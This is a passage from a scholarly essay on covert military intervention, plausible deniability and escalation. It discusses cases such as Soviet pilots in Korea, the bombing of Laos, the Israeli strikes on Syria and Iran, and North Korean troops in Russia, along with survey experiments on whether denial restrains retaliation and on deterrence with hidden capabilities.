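The surviving evidence may make the theory look stronger or weaker than it is. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable that Goddard introduced, notes that a state that hides an intervention often wants it to stay hidden, so it conceals or destroys its files. He expects the evidence to be thinnest for small interventions, recent ones and those by authoritarian governments. He gives the example of Vietnam, where half a century later there was still no official Soviet account and no reliable figure for how many Soviet troops served or died. Historians do not know how often Soviet crews fired missiles at American aircraft themselves and how often they only trained the Vietnamese to do it.

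Reiter compares this with research on terrorism. One study found that scholars may underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism, because authoritarian governments are better at hiding attacks on their soil. The study of collusion could be distorted in a similar way, because a democracy's archives eventually reveal that it kept a rival's secret, while an autocracy may never open its files. Democracies would then seem to collude more than they do.

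Omitting covert interventions also distorts the statistics researchers use to study war in general. Norway secretly sent a token force to the Vietnam War, and the Soviet Union gave China substantial covert help against Japan in the 1930s. Carson says in his reply that two standard datasets of armed conflict have wrongly recorded who fought in some wars and with what consequences. A statistical study could therefore classify a war as free of great-power combat because the great powers had hidden their fighting.

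Better archives could provide more evidence that officials feared a wider war, but they could not show whether Truman would have caused one by revealing the Soviet pilots in 1951. The most useful evidence would come from cases in which governments exposed similar interventions, and the Spanish examples suggest that exposure was not always disastrous.

### Leaders who create the danger

Weeks's objection that leaders partly choose the risks they run also applies to Korea. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion, so he helped create the danger he later tried to control by hiding his pilots. A critic could argue that the main question is why he approved the invasion, and that the answer may also largely account for the secrecy.

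Carson's reply, that opponents and third parties also shape the risk, fits Korea too. In the autumn of 1950 the danger grew because the UN command advanced north towards the Yalu and China sent in an army to stop it. Stalin was responding to a danger that three other governments had helped to create. Weeks accepts that her objection is weaker against evidence from within a single case, where a historian can follow one leader through changing circumstances, than against the pattern across all 16 interventions.

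### How much was at stake

Schuessler doubts that escalation can be both dreaded by every major power and hard to control. Carson offers one answer to this doubt. Another is that both can be true if each side wants the other to give way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. Both dread a crash, but each holds on a little longer in the hope that the other will turn. Governments can drift into a war that neither wants in the same way, particularly when each has a public that will punish it for backing down.

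This does not address his suspicion that moderate stakes explain much of the secrecy. Suppose fighting openly would cut a power's chance of losing a local war from 50% to 20%, but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a general war that would do it 100 units of harm. It should fight openly if 30% of the harm from defeat is more than 3 units, which means defeat would do it more than 10 units of harm. If defeat would do less harm than that, it should stay hidden and accept a greater chance of losing.

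Korea allows a rough comparison, because China and the Soviet Union faced the same crisis in October 1950 with different stakes. A North Korean defeat would have put American troops on China's border, close to its main industrial region, and China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The Soviet Union, which had less to lose despite its own short border with North Korea, sent disguised pilots. Nikita Khrushchev, whose memoirs Lineer quotes, recalled Stalin accepting that North Korea might fall and that the Americans would then be his neighbours in the Far East.

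The comparison supports Schuessler, although the evidence about Stalin is mixed. A Soviet diplomat said in 1969 that Moscow had been ready to send five divisions if North Korea seemed likely to be overrun. Reiter noted that China needed a force too large to hide, whatever it thought of the stakes.

In Schuessler's example of a war over Taiwan, secrecy would also be impractical. China could not hide an invasion fleet, and neither China nor the United States could pass off a battle between their navies as the work of volunteers. Such a war would fall outside the limits Carson sets for his theory, so it would not refute it. But those limits make the theory less reassuring, because if secrecy works only where the powers can accept defeat, it helps contain the wars that were already least likely to become world wars.

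### When silence encourages intervention

If rivals keep each other's secrets, secret intervention becomes safer, and governments may do more of it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Carson accepted the point in his interview with E-International Relations, saying that collusion "helps make conflict safe for foreign involvement, which is not without downsides."

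In a July 1952 estimate, the State Department judged that Moscow feared the consequences of flying over UN territory. It also concluded that Soviet leaders "almost certainly" believed they could commit more air power to North Korea by their existing methods without serious risk of a wider war. Communist jet fighter strength had more than doubled since truce talks began a year earlier. American silence contributed to the increase by giving Moscow little reason to stop, though it was not the only cause.

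Whether collusion makes the world safer depends on how many extra interventions it encourages. If it cuts the chance that an intervention leads to a large war from 5% to 1%, it lowers the overall risk of a large war as long as the number of interventions rises less than fivefold. That condition seems fairly easy to meet. But the calculation leaves out the people living where the war is fought, who may suffer longer because outside powers find it safe to take part.

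Exposure can also increase intervention. *Doubling Down* (Otto and Spaniel 2021) models a state that has caught an opponent acting in secret. If the state reveals what it knows, an opponent with little resolve will stop to save face. A determined opponent may continue openly and do more, because it no longer has to limit itself to what it can hide.

Suppose, for illustration, that a secret intervention does the detector 3 units of harm. Exposing it reduces the harm to 0 if the intervener stops, but raises it to 8 if the intervener is determined and escalates. The detector should expose the intervention only if the chance that the intervener is determined is below 3/8. Above that, it does better to keep quiet, even if it has no domestic hawks to worry about. If it is unsure which kind of intervener it faces, it will sometimes expose a determined one and regret it.

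Moral hazard also has a limit in the model. If the secret intervention did 6 units of harm to the detector, exposing it would be worth trying unless the chance of facing a determined intervener was above 75%. More harmful secret interventions are therefore more likely to be exposed, which may deter less determined interveners from starting. Otto and Spaniel find that making secret action more powerful can therefore make it less common.

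The United States may also have kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea because it feared the Soviet response. Soviet commanders kept their pilots in the north largely because a captured Russian would have revealed Soviet involvement. If Washington had already revealed it, Moscow would have had less reason to keep them there. American analysts thought UN forces could hold their ground unless the Soviet Union made a major effort, so provoking one would have been foolish. Nitze's recollection suggests that Washington feared the American public's reaction. Both fears could have been at work, and either would have led to the same silence.

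### Victims that stay quiet

Carson built his theory for long covert interventions in other countries' wars. He told E-International Relations that isolated raids often have other explanations. If his reasoning is sound, though, it should also apply to a government that has itself been attacked and wants to avoid a larger fight. Syria and Iran have been in that position.

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. American and Israeli intelligence believed that it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and UN inspectors concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. George W. Bush recalls in *Decision Points* (2010) that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy to avoid forcing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate.

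Israel said nothing, but Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without causing damage. Assad later told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building. Syria admitted the attack but concealed what it had lost, which left its public with much less to be angry about. It did not retaliate militarily, and the following May the two governments announced indirect peace talks through Turkey.

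Olmert had hoped for this outcome, but Assad had other reasons to keep quiet. An undeclared reactor broke Syria's agreement with UN nuclear inspectors, and Israel's armed forces were much stronger than his own. In April 2008 the United States published photographs and a video about the reactor, and Syria still did not retaliate. Bush explained that earlier disclosure might have increased the risk of a confrontation. Seven months may have been long enough for that risk to pass, or Assad may never have intended to fight. Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018.

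Iran took a more public position in April 2024. After an Israeli air strike killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus on 1 April, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April. Its president, Ebrahim Raisi, then promised a severe response to even the smallest attack on Iranian territory. On 19 April a strike damaged the radar of an air-defence battery near Isfahan. American officials quickly told reporters that Israel was responsible, but the Israeli government did not claim the strike.

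Iranian state media reported that air defences had shot down a few small drones. The foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, compared them to children's toys and said that nobody had shown a link to Israel. Iran did not retaliate. Raisi's threat had exposed him to what Fearon called audience costs, the domestic political costs of making a public threat and then backing down. Denying the attack let him hold back without openly breaking his word. The strike had also done very little damage, so Iran might have let it pass anyway.

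The calm lasted less than six months. On 31 July a bomb killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, in a guesthouse in Tehran, and Iran immediately blamed Israel. On 1 October, after Israel had also killed the leader of Hezbollah in Beirut, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel answered on 26 October with air strikes that it openly announced. Iran admitted that the strikes had killed several of its soldiers, played down the damage and threatened to respond, but it had not done so when Israel began a twelve-day war against it in June 2025. Iran had also held back in April 2024, after an attack that neither government acknowledged. Denial may have made restraint easier then, but Iran's restraint after the October strikes shows that it could hold back without it.

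## Whether denial works once everyone knows

Carson thinks refusing to admit an intervention helps to restrain escalation even after the press has exposed it. This is easy to doubt, since a denial that fools nobody would seem to leave the other side's hawks as angry as an admission would. Governments have still relied on such denials, as the United States did in Laos for more than five years.

### The bombing of Laos

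In 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union, China, North Vietnam and other governments signed an agreement in Geneva that made Laos neutral and barred foreign troops. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there anyway, and the CIA armed a force of Hmong highlanders to fight them. In December 1964 American aircraft began bombing in Laos.

Two days before the first raid, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed to announce nothing and, if an aircraft went down, to insist that it had been escorting a reconnaissance flight at the Laotian government's request. Within weeks, in January 1965, two aircraft went down during a raid on a bridge. American newspapers reported the bombing, but the administration still did not officially admit it.

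Denial appealed to Washington because of several audiences. The Laotian prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, had approved the raids, but he led an officially neutral government and wanted no publicity. American officials also thought Moscow could more easily ignore bombing that Washington did not admit. The Soviet Union had co-chaired the Geneva conference with Britain, so an open violation would have called for some Soviet reaction. Johnson also worried about doves at home, and silence kept them from debating another air war.

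In March 1970, after Senate hearings and a run of newspaper reports, Richard Nixon publicly described the American role in Laos, including the air strikes. Neither Moscow nor Beijing sent forces to fight Americans there in response. They had shown the same restraint before the admission, so it is hard to credit that restraint to the denial. But Nixon was already withdrawing troops from Vietnam, and an admission in 1965 might have been more dangerous. The case is good evidence that officials expected denial to help, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

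### Tankers in the Persian Gulf

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling two groups the same story and changing only whether the attacker admits the act. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments of this kind with American respondents. Everyone read a fictional news item in which foreign warships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. The attacking country's foreign minister claimed responsibility in one version and denied it in the other. Respondents then rated four possible responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

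In September 2022, 954 people read that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Another 477 read the same story about Qatar, which has much better relations with the United States. In July 2023, 492 people read a version with overwhelming evidence against Iran. In it, sailors had recognised the ships, the American government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence services and journalists had found evidence that Iran's leaders had given the order.

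| Accused country and evidence | Respondents | Effect of denial on support for escalation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, independent observers | 954 | −13.7 | −16.3 to −11.2 |
| Qatar, independent observers | 477 | −20.4 | −24.4 to −16.4 |
| Iran, overwhelming evidence | 492 | −3.0 | −6.4 to +0.4 |

Denial greatly reduced support for using force when the evidence was modest. In the first Iranian version, average support fell by 22% for air strikes and 19% for war. When the evidence was overwhelming, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The version with overwhelming evidence is the closest to an open secret, so it is the fairest test of Carson's claim, and it supports the claim only weakly.

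Among people who read Iran's denial, average support for escalation was about 48 with modest evidence and 64 with overwhelming evidence. Among those who read its admission, the averages were closer, at about 62 and 68. The comparison is rough, because different people took part ten months apart. The pattern still makes sense, since a denial works only if there is some doubt about who was responsible, and an admission removes that doubt whatever the other evidence.

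The researchers tested three reasons why denial might calm people. It might make them less certain who attacked. It might reduce their fear that doing nothing would damage their country's reputation, since an attacker that denies responsibility is not openly daring anyone to respond. It might also make the attack feel less insulting. In the first Iranian version, they estimated that uncertainty accounted for 32% of the effect, reputation for 22% and insult for 10%. In the Qatari version, uncertainty accounted for 60%, probably because people found a denial from a friendlier country more believable.

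These reasons can influence one another. Someone who doubts that Iran was responsible, for example, will probably feel less insulted. When the researchers allowed for this, uncertainty accounted for 21% of the effect in the first Iranian version, reputation for 18% and insult for 6%, which left much of the effect unexplained.

Uncertainty fits Carson's argument poorly, because a person who believes the denial does not know who was responsible. Reputation and insult fit it better, since they could affect people who know the denial is false. When the evidence was overwhelming, Iran's denial still reduced concern about reputation by about 6 points out of 100, but it no longer clearly affected how insulted people felt. It also still created some doubt about who was responsible. Accounting for that doubt left no sign that denial reduced support for escalation.

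This last result depends on the strong assumption that nothing else influenced both how certain people were and how much they wanted to retaliate. People who dislike war may persuade themselves that the evidence is weak, which would make doubt look more important than it is. The researchers adjusted for how hawkish each respondent was, but that may not capture everything that makes people want to believe a denial.

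Carson's theory requires denial to calm hawks in particular. In the first Iranian version, denial reduced support for escalation about as much among hawkish respondents as among others. Across the three experiments, the researchers checked whether the effect varied with hawkishness, national chauvinism, or trust in other countries, the news and the government, and found a significant difference in only 3 of the 15 comparisons. In one of those three, denial seemed to have no calming effect on the more chauvinistic respondents when the evidence was overwhelming. That result counts against Carson's theory, though it may be due to chance.

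### An explosion in Poland

*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, by Pischedda and Cheon, reports a less favourable result from a survey experiment about Russia, conducted with 854 US residents in May 2022, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued. In the scenario, intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident.

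Some respondents read that Russia had claimed responsibility, and others read that it had denied responsibility. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for going to war against Russian forces there. Those who read the denial were less willing to stop the weapons shipments. In this scenario, denial would have reduced Russia's leverage somewhat without making retaliation less likely.

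The result is surprising because the possibility of an accident left plenty of room for doubt. One explanation is that Russia has nuclear weapons, so most respondents may have opposed fighting it whoever had caused the explosion, leaving little support for a denial to reduce. Another is that few Americans would have believed the Kremlin in May 2022, so its denial may have created little doubt.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose each group had 427 people and 30% of those who read the claim favoured an air strike. Support in the other group would have to be about 6 percentage points lower for the researchers to be reasonably sure that the difference was not due to chance. A 22% reduction, like the one in the first Iranian version of the tanker story, would lower support from 30% to about 23%, which is barely enough to detect. The finding is therefore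 much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

### Who remains in doubt

Other experiments vary how certain people are about who attacked, without mentioning a denial. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. They treated certainty and timing as aspects of an attack's covertness, and found that covertness affected support for retaliation more than anything else they varied. Support was high whether the attack did a lot of damage or a little.

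*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that its 2,025 American respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack when they were less sure who was behind it. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, which might compare a 70% chance that China was responsible with a 40% chance that the United Kingdom was. The effect of uncertainty depended on the suspected country and the respondent's political party.

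These studies show that doubt restrains people, but not how much doubt remains after the press exposes an operation. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller 2024) found that this depends partly on who the victim is. The researchers told 402 Americans about a fictional terrorist attack that caused hundreds of casualties. Intelligence agencies and journalists suspected an invented armed group. The researchers varied whether the attack hit the respondent's own country or a foreign one, and whether the group claimed responsibility.

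When nobody had claimed the attack, 51% of respondents whose own country was the victim confidently blamed the group, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack on a foreign country. The gap disappeared when the group claimed responsibility. Respondents were more often angry about an attack on their own country, and anger tends to make people feel certain and look for someone to blame. The researchers estimated that anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference.

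Denial may not restrain hawks by creating doubt, since the people most likely to demand retaliation are probably also the most certain about whom to blame. But a denial can still create doubt abroad, so a government that wants its allies' support before it retaliates may have to wait, even if its own public is convinced. After attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, for example, the United States blamed Iran, but Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient.

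### Proxies and cyberattacks

A state can also distance itself from an attack by having an armed group carry it out. Scott Williamson tested whether this works in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, using three surveys in which Americans read about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to the summary of his results in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026), respondents blamed a state less if it had used a proxy. But they were as willing to use force against the proxy as against the sponsor, so the demand for retaliation did not fall.

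Sukin and Hedgecock ran an experiment with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Most of them would soon become army officers, who are generally more hawkish than civilians. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attacker varied between the Iranian army, an Iranian-sponsored insurgent group, and an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack used either armed force or cyber means. Each cadet then chose one response from a list that included armed attacks, cyberattacks, sanctions and doing nothing.

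Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. They define escalation as a response that goes beyond the original attack, either by answering a cyberattack with armed force or by striking a state after an attack by its proxy. On this measure, 41% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack.

This result comes partly from how escalation is measured. An armed attack on Iran was the strongest response on the list, and it counts as only proportionate if the Iranian army has attacked with armed force, so no cadet could escalate in that case. Sukin and Hedgecock recognise the problem and compare the cadets' choices with random picking. After a cyberattack by an Iranian-sponsored group, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack by the same kind of group, 9% did,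 compared with an expected 29%. The cadets therefore had real preferences, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how escalation is defined.

A simpler measure is the share of cadets who wanted any armed or cyber response. That share was about 10 percentage points higher when the attackers were insurgents with no named sponsor than when they were the Iranian army. The increases for a sponsored group and for a cyberattack were about half as large and could be due to chance.

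The cadets' views on attacking Iran itself bear more directly on Carson's theory. When the Iranian army had used armed force or a cyberattack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. Only 7% did when an Iranian-sponsored group was responsible, although 71% of the cadets who read about that group thought its ties to Iran were strong. One cadet explained that attacking Iran "would cause way too much conflict in the long run".

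Keeping the fighting away from the sponsor looks like the restraint Carson describes, but the cadets had not read a denial from Iran. They may have thought that the insurgents were acting partly on their own, or that the attackers were the right ones to punish. Either view would protect a state that uses a proxy much more than one that secretly sends its own pilots.

### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of deniability, and they asked people about different responses.

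| Study | What the researchers varied | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* | Admission or denial | 954, 477 and 492 Americans | Denial reduced support for escalation, but only slightly against overwhelming evidence |
| Pischedda and Cheon | Admission or denial | 854 Americans | No significant effect on support for an air strike or war |
| Hedgecock and Sukin | Certainty, timing, damage and type of attack | Members of the public | Certainty and timing mattered most |
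| Williamson | Direct attack or attack by a proxy | Americans in three surveys | Less blame for the sponsor, but no less support for force against the proxy |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Attacker, and cyber or armed attack | 735 US military cadets | More escalation relative to the first attack, but fewer armed attacks on a state |

Only the tanker and Poland experiments tested what a denial adds. Their results conflict less than they seem to if denial has a large effect when the adversary is a weaker, non-nuclear country and the evidence is modest, but a small effect when people are already sure or already afraid of war. This explanation fits the existing results, but it has not been tested, because no single experiment has varied all these conditions. A useful test would tell the same story about Iran and Russia, and give some respondents weak evidence and others strong evidence.

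Much of the remaining disagreement comes from studies measuring different outcomes. A government may become more likely to respond but less likely to attack the sponsoring state. This is escalation if a study counts any response, but restraint if it counts only attacks on the sponsor. Attacks on the sponsor are the better measure for testing Carson's theory, which concerns large-scale war between major powers, but people who live where the proxy fights would have good reason to prefer counting any response.

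### From a survey to a crisis

A large change in public opinion may not change what a leader does. Suppose a president orders an air strike only if most voters support one, and a denial reduces the share in favour by 22%. The denial prevents the strike only if between 50% and 64% of voters would have supported it after an admission. With less support than that, the president would have held back anyway. With more, a majority would still be in favour after the denial, so the president would strike.

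A survey also cannot show how people respond to one another, because each respondent answers alone and hears no opposition leader call the denial a lie. If denial works by preventing common knowledge, so that each hawk is unsure whether the others will treat the matter as settled, a survey will miss the effect. These experiments also miss any effect of collusion. Carson expects the two governments to protect the secret together, but respondents were never told that their own government was pretending not to know who was responsible.

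Leaders have better information than survey respondents, so a denial is less likely to make them doubt who was responsible. Leaders may also care more about reputation, and a denial can give them an excuse to hold back, as it may have for Iran after the 2024 strike near Isfahan. Cadets are closer to the military than ordinary voters, but they have no experience advising a president.

Pischedda and colleagues acknowledge that a fictional attack cannot make people as angry as a real one. By their argument, angrier people would be more certain whom to blame, so a denial may work less well in a real crisis than in a survey. Experiments, however, avoid one bias in the historical record. Governments presumably deny an action when they expect denial to work, so denial looks more effective in that record than it would be in a randomly chosen crisis.

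The stories in these surveys also differ from most of Carson's cases. They describe sudden attacks, mostly on Americans, whereas a covert intervention usually involves helping one side in someone else's war for months. People may tolerate a foreign adviser with a distant army more readily than a warship that sinks their tankers, whether or not anyone admits to sending either. The experiments may therefore understate how easily governments can tolerate an unacknowledged intervention.

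### Whether interventions can still stay hidden

Denial matters more if secrecy has become harder to maintain. Joseph and Poznansky argue in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (2017) that communication technology makes covert operations more likely to be exposed, and that leaders take this into account. They studied declassified American attempts to subvert foreign governments during the Cold War through military means or election interference. American leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives when the target country had dense communication networks, and this held for five measures of those networks.

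Leaders tended to avoid places where exposure was likely, which suggests that they did not expect denying an exposed operation to work as well as keeping it secret. But they may have feared failure more than escalation, because a government that learns of a plot against it can arrest the plotters. Exposure does much less damage to an air campaign. American aircraft could keep bombing Laos after newspapers had reported the raids.

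Joseph and Poznansky suggest that covert operations of the Cold War kind may be a thing of the past. That goes beyond their data, which end with the Cold War, and Russia's undeclared intervention in Ukraine in 2014 shows that at least one government was still willing to try one. The tanker experiments suggest that denial could remain useful after exposure because some people doubt even good evidence. But they also suggest that denial will become less effective as evidence accumulates, and satellites and mobile phones now supply a great deal of it.

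### North Korean soldiers in Russia's war

North Korea's intervention in Russia's war against Ukraine went from denial to acknowledgment. On 18 October 2024, South Korea's intelligence service announced that North Korea had shipped about 1,500 special forces soldiers to Russia. The service published satellite images and said Russia had given the men Russian uniforms and false identity papers. Within weeks, American officials estimated that more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers were in Russia, most of them in the Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had occupied in August.

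A North Korean diplomat at the United Nations dismissed reports that North Korean soldiers were in Russia as groundless rumours. The Kremlin had earlier called similar claims fake. When a journalist asked Putin about satellite images on 24 October 2024, he neither confirmed nor denied that the soldiers were there. In January 2025 Ukraine captured two of them and published videos of their interrogation. Neither government admitted the deployment until late April, when Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, praised the North Koreans for helping to retake Kursk. Two days later North Korea confirmed that Kim Jong Un had sent them.

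The most visible escalation came while Russia and North Korea were still refusing to admit that North Korean troops had been deployed. In November 2024 Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia, and American officials told reporters that the North Korean troops were a major reason. Ukraine fired the missiles on 19 November. Two days later Russia launched a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Putin publicly called it a response to the use of Western weapons.

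The acknowledgment in April brought no comparable reaction. South Korea had said in October that it might consider sending weapons to Ukraine, but it did not start sending them after North Korea's announcement. No new country joined the fighting on Ukraine's side. In June Russia announced that North Korea would send another 6,000 people, this time military engineers and construction workers to clear mines and rebuild in Kursk.

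This sequence is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Carson's claim, in which denial keeps the risk of escalation low and admission raises it. It is easier to reconcile with the full theory, which also requires any government that detects the intervention to help conceal it. South Korea and Ukraine instead publicized the deployment almost as soon as they learned of it, because both wanted other governments to react.

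Russia and North Korea may have spoken openly when they did because they judged it had become safe. Gerasimov made his announcement while claiming victory in Kursk, after Donald Trump had replaced Biden and begun pressing for a settlement. Putin had similarly waited until after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 to admit that Russian soldiers had helped seize it.

The North Koreans fought mainly on Russian territory, and this limit may have mattered more than the denials. Their presence there was easier to defend as help for an ally under attack, and after the announcement both governments cited the mutual defence treaty they had signed in June 2024 to justify the deployment. The Russia-Ukraine border was a conspicuous place to stop, as the line between Pyongyang and Wonsan had been for Soviet pilots in 1951, and it remained so after the deployment became public.

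## What secrecy costs in deterrence

Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect it to fail or bring punishment, so a state cannot deter anyone with forces they do not know about. This problem mostly does not arise in Carson's cases, because rival governments usually detect each other's interventions. For example, once American intelligence had found the Soviet pilots over Korea, American planners could take them into account when deciding where to send bombers.

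### Threats that nobody has heard of

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades near B-59, a Soviet submarine, to make it surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, because Moscow had loaded the weapon in secret. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare it for firing, and a senior officer on board talked him out of it. The Americans might have been much more careful if they had known about the torpedo.

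Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons, but it has told nobody about the machine when a rogue American general sends his bombers. When the Soviet ambassador reveals it, another American general dismisses the news as a trick. A threat can therefore fail because people have not heard of it or because they do not believe it. Henry Kissinger, whose formula Holmes (2020) cites in *Article Review 145*, described deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero.

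An example with invented numbers shows how much an unknown threat wastes. Suppose a forbidden act gains the actor 10 units if it succeeds and loses the actor 20 if an enforcer stops it. The enforcer stops 90% of attempts. An actor who knows this expects

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17

and refrains. An actor who has never heard of the enforcer expects to gain 10 and goes ahead, so the enforcer has to stop every such attempt by force. If 100 people want to commit the act, the results are as follows.

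| Enforcer | Share of attempts it can stop | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Known | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Known | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Known | 30% | 100 | 70 |

In this example, a known enforcer deters everyone if it can stop more than a third of attempts, so a fairly weak known enforcer prevents more than a strong hidden one. The hidden enforcer also has to act 100 times. If each intervention had a 2% chance of exposing it, it would have only a 13% chance of staying hidden throughout.

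An actor can be deterred without being certain that the enforcer exists. If it thinks the probability is *q*, its expected payoff from acting is 10 − 27*q*, so it refrains if *q* is above 37%. A strong rumour can therefore provide much of the deterrence that an announcement would. Israel's nuclear arsenal, which other governments have long suspected but Israel has never acknowledged, is an intermediate case between secrecy and announcement.

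Even a well-known threat will not stop everyone. Someone who valued success at more than 180 units would accept a 90% chance of losing 20. A threat also fails if obeying it brings no safety. In the example, an actor who expected an 85% chance of losing 20 units even after obeying would also expect −17 from refraining, and would have no reason to obey. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a coercer has to convince its target both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. An enforcer that nobody knows about cannot make any such promise. Greater power makes a threat more credible but a promise of restraint less so, which is why the article advises powerful states to build a reputation for restraint.

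### When states show what they can do

Even if hidden weapons deter nobody, states have a reason to hide some of them, because some weapons and techniques stop working once the opponent understands them. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. A tank is still useful after the enemy has read about it, but a cyberattack that depends on a flaw in the enemy's software may be useless once the enemy repairs the flaw. Hiding such a capability protects its military value but gives up its deterrent value, and proving that it exists may destroy both.

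*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that a state's choice to conceal or reveal a military capability depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and on how easily the opponent can respond.

| | Opponent can respond quickly | Opponent will respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Conceal | Could go either way |
| The state has substitutes | Could go either way | Reveal |

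One example of a capability to conceal is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. If Moscow had learned of the weaknesses the programme exploited, it could probably have fixed them fairly easily. By contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence messages after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Publishing them let Washington show that Moscow was lying about the airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were a slow-moving bureaucracy that would probably resist changing its radio procedures.

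The enforcer in the earlier example faces the same choice. Suppose its 90% success rate depends on a secret method, and people who learn about the method find ways around it. If the rate falls to 50%, the actor expects −5 and still refrains, so the enforcer should reveal itself. If it falls to 25%, the actor expects a gain of 2.5 and goes ahead, so the enforcer would lose a good method without deterring the actor.

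Austin Long, interviewed for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), thinks revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime rivalries, where it can change what the opponent decides to build. He says a state in a crisis can reveal a capability to make the opponent back down, but the opponent may repair the weakness it exploits and return two years later. A state fighting a major war, he says, will simply use what it has.

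His main case is the American effort to track Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. In the 1960s Washington kept its success secret because it had no equally good source of warning and thought the Soviets could soon make their submarines quieter. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, betrayed the secret. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States could track them again, and American admirals spoke about it much more openly, including to Congress. They believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines however much they knew. A former official said the Americans had wanted Moscow to see the challenge as too great to overcome.

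Long thinks the display was fairly effective, but the case does not separate its effect from other causes. Holmes attributes the Soviet retreat to home waters partly to longer missile ranges and an old Soviet preference for defence, so Walker's spying may have mattered less than Long suggests. The case does show that a state can reveal a capability to a rival government without telling the public, since Walker's information reached Soviet commanders while the American press knew nothing about it.

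A state can sometimes deter with a weapon and still protect its secrets by showing what the weapon does but hiding how it works. In Holmes's example, a navy proves it can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Moscow learn that they worked while feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes also argues against extreme secrecy on purely military grounds, because forces that can't practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly when they need it.

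### Coercion without a signature

A state might also try to make its target understand a threat while everyone else stays in doubt. One way is an unclaimed attack, in which the state hurts an opponent to show that it is determined to win a dispute, but neither claims nor denies responsibility. To influence the target and keep the attack deniable, the attacker needs the target to know who did it and what they want while other countries remain unsure. It is puzzling how this could work if both audiences have seen the same evidence.

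Pischedda and colleagues attribute the difference to the victims' anger, which makes them surer than outsiders about whom to blame and less careful with the evidence. The researchers compare the two audiences to a murder victim's family and the jury, since the family is often sure of the defendant's guilt when the jury is not.

An unclaimed attack is an unreliable way to send a message, because the victim may feel certain on limited evidence and still blame the wrong country. It is an even less reliable way to convey what the attacker wants. A country that has worked out who sabotaged its pipeline may still not know which of its policies the saboteur objects to.

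Making people angry is also a poor way to coerce them because they may refuse to give in. When Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in 2007, cyberattacks disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonian ministers blamed Russia, but Russia denied involvement and NATO did not formally accuse it. The attackers kept some deniability abroad while leaving Estonian leaders in little doubt about who was responsible, but Estonia did not move the memorial back.

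Sukin and Hedgecock similarly think that deniable attacks in general "often do little on their own to deter or coerce". Deniability may also make the attacker harder to deter. If a state attacks through a proxy, its victim can easily retaliate against the proxy, but this hardly hurts the sponsor. To deter the sponsor, the victim may feel it has to escalate beyond the original attack.

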